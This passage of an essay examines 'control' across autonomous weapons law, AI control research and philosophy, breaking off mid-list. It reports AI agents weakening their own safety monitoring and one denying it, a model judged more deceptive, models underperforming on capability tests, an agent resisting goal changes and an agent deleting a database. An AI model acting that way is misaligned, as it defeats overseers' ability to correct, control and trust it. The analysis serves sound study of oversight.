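Swarms are groups of drones or other machines that coordinate with one another. The ICRC warns that they may show emergent behaviours, patterns that arise from interactions between the machines. People could then predict a swarm's performance only as probabilities that depend on what it is likely to encounter. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that swarms that use machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

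Artillery gunners also have only probabilities, but they can use them to anticipate where shells are likely to land. Suppose shells scatter around the aim point with a standard deviation of 50 metres in each direction. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the share of shells that land more than r metres away is e^(−r²/5000). About one shell in 90 lands more than 150 metres from the aim point, and about one in 270,000 lands more than 250 metres away. The gunner can therefore draw a circle on a map and check whether there is a school inside it.

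The objection is right that a weapon isn't out of control merely because its effects are probabilistic, but it doesn't show that swarms are as predictable as shells. Gunners know from test firings and physics how shells scatter. The scatter is centred on a point they chose and hardly depends on who is standing nearby. In a swarm, each machine's strikes depend on what its sensors detect and on what the other machines do.

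A commander also can't judge the risk of many mistakes at once from the average number alone. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of striking the wrong object. If their mistakes are independent, the average is one wrong strike, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. If the drones share a single judgement about what counts as a target, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 strikes are wrong.

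So the ICRC's conclusion holds for swarms whose worst outcomes nobody can estimate, but not for every swarm, since engineers could limit one to a small area, a short operating time and a set number of strikes. Knowing the probabilities doesn't make an attack lawful, however. Shelling a whole town to hit several separate military posts is indiscriminate even if the gunner knows exactly how the shells will scatter.

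### From the rolling text to the adopted report

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

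By 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained a rule close to the ICRC's, prohibiting the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. It also stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make sure their use and effects comply with international law.

The draft then listed measures for achieving this, most of which would have been familiar to a mine expert in 1907. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should be able to deactivate the weapons in time. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Another measure was to restrict the weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter.

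The restriction to military objects was gone by July 2026. The ICRC objected to this change in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), because tanks and warships are always military objectives, while a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. But the July draft kept the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Unlike the December text, it also required that the weapons' functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

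The experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. According to a Washington Post report summarised in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), US and Russian diplomats rewrote the text intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted the words requiring weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Another summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), reports that they also had a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets removed. A third summary, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that ethical considerations were also removed and that each country brought about ten lawyers.

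A week later, Austria's delegate confirmed part of this story, complaining that a few delegations had brought "many partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The complaint appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

At the same meeting Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the experts, said the report still requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with international law, and specifies how "such control and human judgment is exercised". He said its measures for reducing risk are based on a further requirement that people can understand the "use and anticipated effects" of the weapons in different circumstances. He mentioned prohibitions but did not list them.

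The definition of the weapons also changed. Paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target without a human operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". Under the December draft, a weapon could qualify even if someone used it only to damage objects or cause injury. The new wording may exclude few weapons, although it looks narrower, because a weapon only has to be capable of killing. Sari, who also wrote this post, argues that "capable" could even cover sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack, and that states might then have to review these under Article 36.

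The customary rule against indiscriminate weapons applies whatever the report contains, so deleting "predictable and reliable" did not make unpredictable weapons lawful. But the words would have been useful while engineers were still designing and testing a weapon, because a reviewer could have demanded evidence that it was predictable and reliable. A rule about effects in attack applies mainly later, to the commander who has already received the weapon.

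### The Review Conference

The CCW includes 128 states, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They met in Geneva in November for a Review Conference. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for one.

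*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposed mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became weaker. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft text was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

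The experts will continue drafting until 2028, and the conference left it to them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Since they also work by consensus, a single state can still prevent a binding treaty under the CCW. States that want a binding treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the countries that object would probably not join.

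### Whether existing law is enough

At the September meeting, Russia's delegate argued that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for new restrictions. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

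The United States has long taken a similar position. A working paper it submitted to the experts in March 2019, CCW GGE (2019), applies existing legal requirements to autonomous functions. These include distinction between civilians and military targets, and proportionality between civilian harm and military advantage. In the US view, the people who use a weapon must comply with the law, but the weapon itself need not make legal judgements. Autonomy may help people comply if it makes strikes more accurate.

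Much of this is right. The existing ban on weapons that nobody can aim also covers autonomous ones, and Article 36 already obliges most states to check weapons for this problem. The ICRC itself bases its argument on existing law. A more precise weapon could also save civilians, though greater accuracy does not help if the target profile is wrong, as it was for the trucks.

States disagree about what existing law requires. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports a dispute over whether a "specific military objective" can be a whole class of targets. If a class is enough, a commander can send a drone to destroy any enemy tank it finds. If it isn't, the same attack may be unlawful however well the drone recognises tanks.

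Article 36 can't settle such disputes, because each state applies its own reading and reviews its own weapons. It also doesn't set a figure for how confident a reviewer must be. A new treaty requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" would not automatically solve this, because that phrase is almost as vague as the rules it would clarify. Limits on duration, area and targets are easier to check, and states could apply the one-hour rule of 1907 without agreeing on what counts as predictable.

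### Unintended engagements

The US Defense Department's own rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use in the field (annotated text in Scharre 2023). Semi-autonomous weapons, which include some "fire and forget" missiles, engage only targets that a human operator has selected (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024).

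The directive is meant to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers civilian damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The failures that the directive lists as possible causes include human error, decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as well as malfunctions.

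The directive therefore compares a strike with what people intended, not with the weapon's specification. On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted the programmed criteria, which the board considered too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed, and the Patriot crew, who had very little time, fired in self-defence. The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but nobody intended to shoot down an allied aircraft.

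The law of war and the directive would classify some cases differently. Hitting an ally's tank by mistake is an unintended engagement, but it need not break the rules that protect civilians. Those rules are broken when an officer deliberately attacks a market, even though the strike is intended. CNAS (2021), a proposal from a Washington think tank, lists "loss of control of the system" and "unintended engagements" as separate dangers. This makes sense because the Patriot crew misidentified what they were shooting at, but they could have held their fire and so had not lost control of the battery.

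The directive is under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, but according to 谭, the government had not published a new version by late September. Some provisions of the 2023 version resemble those deleted in Geneva. In a letter about the revision, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy manipulates these weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. A weapon manipulated this way might follow its specification throughout.

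## AI control research and official definitions of loss of control

Researchers in AI control plan for the possibility that the AI system itself is an adversary. They count a deployment as controlled if its outcomes stay acceptable even when the AI is trying to make them unacceptable. According to CSET, researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023.

### Control without trust

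Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* distinguishes control from alignment, the aim of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Redwood is mainly concerned with *scheming*, in which a model chooses its actions to gain power eventually and hides that it is doing so. Here, alignment means making sure that the model isn't scheming, and control means making sure that it couldn't defeat the safety measures around it even if it were. A scheming model can then cause a catastrophe only if both have failed. Redwood compares this to a company that can't be sure all its employees are honest, so it designs its security to withstand a few dishonest ones.

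Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, to pay its bills. The agent can spend at most $500 a day, and a bookkeeper checks the payments every Friday. If the agent starts stealing, it can take at most $3,500 before the next check. If the company can afford that loss, and the agent can't raise the limit or fool the bookkeeper, the deployment is controlled with respect to money. If the company then gives the agent unrestricted use of an account with $2 million in it, the deployment is no longer controlled, even though the agent hasn't changed.

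| | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The agent pays the bills honestly. If it tried to steal, it could take at most $3,500. | The agent pays the bills honestly, but it could take $2 million if it tried. |
| **Not aligned** | The agent tries to steal and can take at most $3,500. | The agent tries to steal and can take $2 million. |

An honest agent with free use of an account may pay every bill correctly for years. Its record shows conformance but not what would happen if it tried to steal, so conformance is not enough for control. Control doesn't require conformance either, because a spending limit applies whatever the agent does. Control is a property of the deployment, which includes the model, its permissions, its safeguards and the people who check on it, so judging whether a model is controlled requires knowing where it is running and what it can reach.

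In this definition, the controller is the company that develops or deploys the AI, and it aims to keep the consequences of the deployment within what it considers acceptable. It needs safeguards that the AI can't defeat and a sound estimate of the AI's abilities, but it does not need to know the AI's goals. This is closer to Leveson's safety constraints than to Kalman's controllability, since the company only has to keep the system out of certain states. An agent with no permissions would easily meet this definition but be useless, which is why CSET includes getting useful work out of AI agents in the goal of AI control.

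Planning for the worst case can also help with systems that have no aims. The selling program of 2010 wasn't trying to harm anyone, but the mutual fund company could still have asked how much damage it could do by selling 75,000 contracts as fast as possible. Answering that question would not have required foreseeing how a rule tied to volume would behave in a volatile market. CSET notes that control researchers mostly focus on systems with covert, unwanted goals, though their work can also reduce the harm from rare misbehaviour.

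However, the definition depends on who decides what is acceptable. A fund company might have accepted a risk that fell mainly on other traders. Redwood's standard also covers only catastrophes, and it counts catching a scheming AI before one happens as a success, because the company is then much more likely to shut the AI down. A deployment could meet that standard while causing many smaller harms.

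### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood would call the agent's spending limit a form of control and the Friday check a form of oversight. In their terms, control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either involves policy and governance or comes after the event, and it often serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. Product liability is therefore a form of oversight. Oversight can also be preventive, but then it needs control as well, just as a bookkeeper who spots a theft in progress still has to be able to stop the payment.

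Manheim and Homewood classify the safeguards used in AI control as control, but the tests in which people play the attacker as oversight. They admit that the distinction depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector who rejects faulty goods may be overseeing a production line, or may be a control within a larger system that includes the line. They want the people in charge to state which arrangement they have and why it is enough. That is sensible, because relabelling a check doesn't change when it happens. A bookkeeper who checks an account after an agent has emptied it is too late to prevent the loss, whether the company calls her work control or oversight.

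Adding a person does not guarantee effective oversight. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who approves decisions the computer has already made may provide only the appearance of supervision. They also doubt that anyone can usefully oversee a language model's code changes as it makes them, since even a program's own developers often don't understand what a change will affect.

### Two official wordings

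Official documents mostly define the opposite condition, loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term for cases where general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". CSET describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

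The Safety Report uses the word "control" without explaining it, which Chin and colleagues find is common throughout the literature on loss of control. Its definition allows anyone to be the controller and names no target. The Code is more informative because it lists three powers that people might lose, but it doesn't make clear whether loss of control means losing all three or only one. It also refers to a model, whereas AI control is a property of a deployment. However, the Code does tell companies to consider the software around the model when they assess risks.

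The two texts also differ in how severe a loss of control must be to count. The Safety Report's 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording also covers cases where the path is clear but ruinously expensive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) interprets the new wording as limited to catastrophic and existential risks. The definition doesn't state that limit, but the Safety Report says it is concerned with particularly severe scenarios, which it separates from the misbehaviour of present systems. The Code's definition has no severity threshold, but the Code adds one indirectly by classing loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

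### Whether an obedient system could qualify

A system that follows its instructions can meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. The report says someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, either out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. The system would meet the definition only once nobody, including that person, could call it off, because until then it would be under somebody's control.

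The Safety Report also uses the term "goal misspecification" for the mistake that Wiener warned of, in which the stated goal differs from the intended one. In one experiment it cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were no more accurate. The systems had improved on the measure that training rewarded. The report calls a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with people's intentions, so a model can conform fully to its training objective and still be misaligned.

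The answer is less obvious under the EU Code, because a system that follows one instruction may resist later ones. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running whatever happens. A week later, the company tries to take the site down for repairs, but the agent keeps putting it back up. The agent is obeying the first instruction, but the company can no longer get it to follow a new one. This is an example of "resistance to goal modification", which the Code lists among the possible sources of loss of control. If the company can still unplug the server, it has lost one of the three powers the Code names but can still shut the agent down.

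Writing "whatever happens" was foolish, as Samuel might answer. But people revise instructions because they can't think of everything the first time, and the company needs the power to correct the agent precisely when its first instruction was bad.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to defining loss of control as a failure to conform. Its definition begins with a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. It also covers one that changes safety constraints without authorisation, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The bill treats a departure from instructions, a departure from intentions and a loss of the power to intervene all as loss of control. A system that follows its programming could still meet the definition, but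 only under the later criteria.

All these definitions deal mainly with AI systems that escape human control. The Safety Report sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so widely that they lose the ability to decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it, and adds that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. In either case, every system might be doing exactly what its users ask. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. One of their examples is a court that can no longer work reliably because people have swamped it with fake evidence made with AI, even though each tool did what its user wanted.

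### Degrees of loss

If the term covers everything from a misplaced purchase to human extinction, it isn't much use to a government deciding what to prepare for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore proposed three grades in *The Loss of Control Playbook*:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
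- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The grades are based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it has started. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of which had enough detail to estimate their economic cost. Eight of these were bounded, including two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. The other four were strict, and all ended in human extinction.

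Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, a US government threshold for national-level events adjusted for inflation. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, roughly twenty times as much. They conclude that the term "loss of control" doesn't cover present-day incidents, such as when a coding agent deleted a company's database against explicit instructions.

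That conclusion is less well supported than the grades. Stix and colleagues chose works about the implications of future AI progress, whose writers have little reason to describe a deleted database. The absence of small cases may reflect those writers' interests more than the meaning of "loss of control". Their other argument is stronger, at least for Europe. A literal reading of the EU Code would include the deleted database, because the users could not reliably direct the agent, but one deleted database has no significant impact on the EU market.

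Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every point on the chart lies on the diagonal. A severe market crash that ended within minutes would be plotted as persistent. This matters because persistence is the axis that bears on control. Cost measures damage, which can occur without any loss of control. A hurricane, for example, can easily cost more than $1.4 billion.

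They use terms that obscure the case of a system that behaves as designed, because they count misalignment as one kind of malfunction and call the rest "pure malfunctions". By this definition, a model that meets its training objective but not its developers' intentions is malfunctioning, even though an engineer comparing it with its written objective would find no fault.

### Two events at OpenAI

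According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them had later denied it. In both cases, the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to exceed their limits. The company suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents tried too hard to finish the job, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The cause was still unknown two days later, according to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

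EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) describes a case from 3 October in which an agent instructed not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, also applied that instruction to part of the automated security. Whether the agent did what its instructions said depends on how broadly one reads them, but it plainly did not do what OpenAI intended. Better wording might have prevented this, but nobody can write every routine instruction so carefully that no agent could misread it.

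The explanation for the agents' behavior matters less for AI control than for alignment. If the agents were only over-persistent, that is reassuring about their alignment, but an agent that can weaken a safeguard by misreading an instruction could presumably also do it on purpose. EconoTimes reports that neither run stopped automatically. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the coding tasks were internal and that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. If the outcomes stayed acceptable mainly because the agents attempted nothing worse, the deployment was not controlled in Redwood's sense. Other safeguards may have been in place to limit the damage, but outsiders cannot tell whether the deployment was controlled without knowing about them.

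Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends on which official definition is used. They fall far short of the Safety Report's definition because OpenAI regained control easily. Under the EU Code, the company arguably failed to direct its agents reliably, but the effect on the EU market was negligible. Stix and colleagues would call the incidents deviations. The US bill might cover them because the agents altered safety constraints, but not if the routine instructions counted as authorisation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies safety engineering to AI developers. It includes a company's loss of control over its own infrastructure or code among the losses to prevent, and that smaller scale suits these incidents better.

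In September 2026 OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

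OpenAI had failed to make the model it wanted, but it could still decide who would use it. Chin and colleagues' account allows for a company to lose control over one goal while keeping it over a more important one, as OpenAI did. Manheim and Homewood would class the tests and the release decision as oversight, because management judged the model but did not steer it while it ran. Power over release doesn't show that the model was controlled inside the company, where staff may have kept using it. That power also worked only because the tests revealed the problem.

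### Estimating what a system can do

A company can enforce a spending limit only if its agent can't get around it, so any claim of control depends on an estimate of what the agent can do. Redwood argues that abilities are easier to judge than goals, because a model that behaves well under observation may be doing so to appear aligned. Testers can check its abilities by trying many times to make it do something harmful. They can learn from each failure, while an AI that fails once may get caught.

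Even so, if tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood thinks the true figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the tests themselves may be flawed. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming. The overall risk would be 1 in 1,000 using the 1% figure, but between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 using Redwood's range.

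Engineers in other fields also rely on estimates, but an AI model, unlike a lathe, may perform worse because it is being tested. The Safety Report describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. It also reports that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The EU Code requires signatories to use methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, including when it underperforms on purpose. Signatories must draw out at least as much ability as the people likely to misuse the model could. These methods would still miss an ability that nobody thought to test for.

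Redwood concedes that its approach will fail for sufficiently powerful models, and that developers will eventually need alignment. It is hard to know when that point has come. CSET observes that people currently play the attacker in the tests, so the tests may stop being informative once an AI can devise attacks that people can't. A company could then continue to get good results from tests that no longer provided much evidence of control.

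A company can rely less on the estimate of its AI's abilities by limiting where the AI runs, what it can reach and what it may do. Stix and colleagues recommend these limits because researchers don't agree on which abilities would lead to a loss of control. If the bank enforces the $500 daily limit on its own computers, the company only has to judge whether its agent could break into the bank or persuade someone to raise the limit. But the limit also prevents the agent from paying a $10,000 bill, and companies want agents for work that needs wider permissions.

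## Philosophical accounts: who can be said to control a learning machine

Engineers and lawyers usually start with a particular controller, such as a thermostat, a manufacturer or a commander. Philosophers have asked what it takes to control anything at all, mostly to work out when people control their own actions and deserve blame for them. Some have since applied their answers to machines that learn.

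### Dennett's definition

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A child controls a radio-controlled car if she can make it go forwards, reverse, turn and stop as she likes. She doesn't have to be able to make it fly, because flying isn't one of its normal states. Causing something is not enough to control it. Dennett argued that the past causes what we do but doesn't control us, since it gets no feedback from us and can't plan our actions.

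Anyone can list the normal states of a toy car, but it is harder to say which states of a learned system count as normal. Suppose a shop runs a chatbot whose engineers have listed 40 things it does, such as tracking a parcel or switching to Spanish, and can make it do any of them on request. Then a customer finds that it will also haggle over prices, which nobody had thought of. If its normal states are the 40 on the list, the engineers controlled it all along despite the haggling. But then a company could gain control of any system by shortening the list enough. If its normal states include everything it might do with ordinary customers, the engineers couldn't have known whether they controlled it, because they couldn't test for a state they had never imagined.

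The definition is still useful here because it depends on what A wants. Before the discovery, the engineers had no wishes about haggling. Now they want the chatbot to stop, and they can find out whether they can make it stop by changing its instructions or taking it offline. Someone who can always return a system to a state she wants has a kind of control over it, even without a complete list of its states. But she has to notice the unwanted state in time, and a few unplanned discounts are easier to put right than most of the harms people worry about.

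### The responsibility gap

Prediction matters more in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from how people assign blame for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explains the difference by the operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge. Because the manual describes what the device will do, the operator can predict its behavior, and the manufacturer transfers both control and responsibility to him.

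A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. To control a machine, they must be able to predict what it will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict a machine that keeps learning while it works.
4. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

One of his examples is a set of office lifts that learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lifts are still working as designed, because they learn by trial and error and so make mistakes along the way. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that the average waiting time will eventually reach its minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarizes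 the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible. That version is easier to accept, but it implies only that responsibility shrinks, not that it disappears.

The first premise is false in much of the law, since strict liability can make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so this refutes only part of his conclusion. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The lift company may therefore owe the executive money even if nobody who works there deserves punishment.

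One objection to the second premise is that people often control things they can predict only statistically. Matthias replies in a footnote that knowing 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. Requiring a guarantee sets the standard too high. Suppose a tower's records show that one call in 100,000 waits more than 20 minutes, and people make 5,000 calls a day. Nobody can predict who will wait that long, but it will happen about every 20 days, and the chance of a hundred days without it is below 1%. The owner can hardly call it unforeseeable. She can also add a rule that sends the next free lift to any call older than five minutes, which works even if she can't predict what the learning program will do next. However, her figures hold only while the lifts keep behaving as they did, and a program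 that goes on learning may change their behavior.

Makers choose how much a machine may learn, but the third premise treats unpredictability as a fact of nature. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the gallop, but the maker could have capped the robot's speed. Matthias argues that useful machines have to learn on the job, as lifts do when a week-long conference fills one floor. That justifies letting lifts change where they wait between calls, but not letting them ignore a call. He also thinks that we cannot do without such machines, which is plausible for his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, but not for the robot pet.

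Somebody also decided to sell the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the result is random, so she can't blame the coin for it. A company that releases a machine it can't predict seems to be in the same position. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but he calls this a different point.

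Matthias is partly right. Suppose two owners install the same lifts with the same care, but a lift strands an executive in only one of their towers. Both owners took the same risk, so it would be odd to blame just one of them for taking it. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps neither deserves blame. Matthias also describes a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, a loss that society absorbs without looking for a culprit. He doesn't show why a learning machine's unlucky mistakes should be different, unless they become so common or so serious that people can no longer treat them as bad luck.

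Still, the coin-toss reply shows only that someone is responsible, not that anyone was in control. Drunk drivers are responsible for the crashes they cause even though they could not control their cars, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Likewise, a company may be to blame for what a machine does because the company gave up control of it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, have a more demanding idea of control. They borrow it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people guide their actions when the process that produces their actions is their own and responds to reasons. For example, an agoraphobic who sees an injured person in the street and knows he ought to help may still be unable to go outside. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but it doesn't respond to the reason he recognises.

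The Delft account extends this to people who act through machines. It sets two necessary conditions for what diplomats and campaigners in the weapons debate call "meaningful human control":

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would be different too.
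- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

A program can get the right answers without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. The program had learned to detect snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

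Suppose a home-care agency uses a program designed to give every client one visit a day while keeping the nurses' travel time as short as possible. The program does exactly that, but it schedules a three o'clock afternoon visit for a client at the edge of town who needs an insulin injection before breakfast. Moving to the town centre might get her a morning visit, but recovering from her illness wouldn't change the schedule. The program fails the tracking condition because it responds to her address and not to the reason for the visit.

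The agency then buys a better program, which reads medical needs from the clients' records and schedules the injections correctly. As specified, it treats an empty field as "no special need". The programmers know this but assume the agency checks for gaps. The agency's manager knows she is responsible for the schedule but believes the program flags missing data, and she could not have learned otherwise from her training or the manual. No one both understands how the program handles missing data and accepts responsibility for the schedule, so the system fails the tracing condition, even in weeks when every record is complete. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same kind of gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

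In this theory, the controller can be anyone in the chain, including a designer or a legislator, and need not be near the machine when it acts. A person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on doesn't have meaningful control, however close she sits. The machine has to do what the relevant human reasons require, and designers can sometimes achieve this by changing its surroundings. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

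The theory leaves open whose reasons are relevant. If the agency's managers had knowingly accepted late insulin to save on fuel, the first program would have tracked their reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and they hold that the weapon is under her control and the attack is her crime. This makes sense if, as Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the term is supposed to specify the right kind of control for avoiding responsibility gaps, since in these cases it is clear whom to blame. But two people can then agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful control, because they disagree about whose reasons it ought to follow.

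General-purpose AI makes it harder to say who is in control. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the theory of meaningful human control into design requirements for assistants that manage a person's affairs. One requirement is to state explicitly what the system must and must not do within its field of work. But an assistant that books flights, answers email and signs contracts has no single field of work, and it isn't clear who should set the boundaries.

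A system can also follow either the preferences a user shows or the ones she would have on reflection. Suppose she has always taken the 6 a.m. flight, and then has a baby. An assistant that copies her habits will keep booking the early flight. One that acts on what it infers she would now want may serve her better, but she may not understand why it did what it did, so better tracking can weaken tracing.

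### Setting and achieving goals

The accounts so far are about controlling a thing, whereas Chin and colleagues ask what people can get done. They define being in control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, where the goals must be within reach but "not a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. Hoping to win a lottery isn't control under this definition, because hope doesn't work reliably, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Shewhart would have counted the sunrise as controlled, since he counted an eclipse as controlled merely because astronomers can predict it.

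Chin and colleagues deliberately let the context determine what "reliably" means. *The contours of control*, a paper in the philosophy of action, offers a way to measure reliability. It defines an agent's degree of control as the rate at which she succeeds in carrying out an intention across a large and well-selected set of possible circumstances. Someone who would succeed in 95 of 100 such circumstances has more control than someone who would succeed in 60. But the measure depends on who selects the circumstances, and they can only select ones they have thought of.

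For Chin and colleagues, the controller is any person or group that can set goals, and what it uses to achieve them can be anything from a machine to a government department. Being in control has four requirements:

- The controller can set goals, and change them when they turn out badly.
- It has a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- It has requisite variety, meaning enough different responses for whatever gets in its way.
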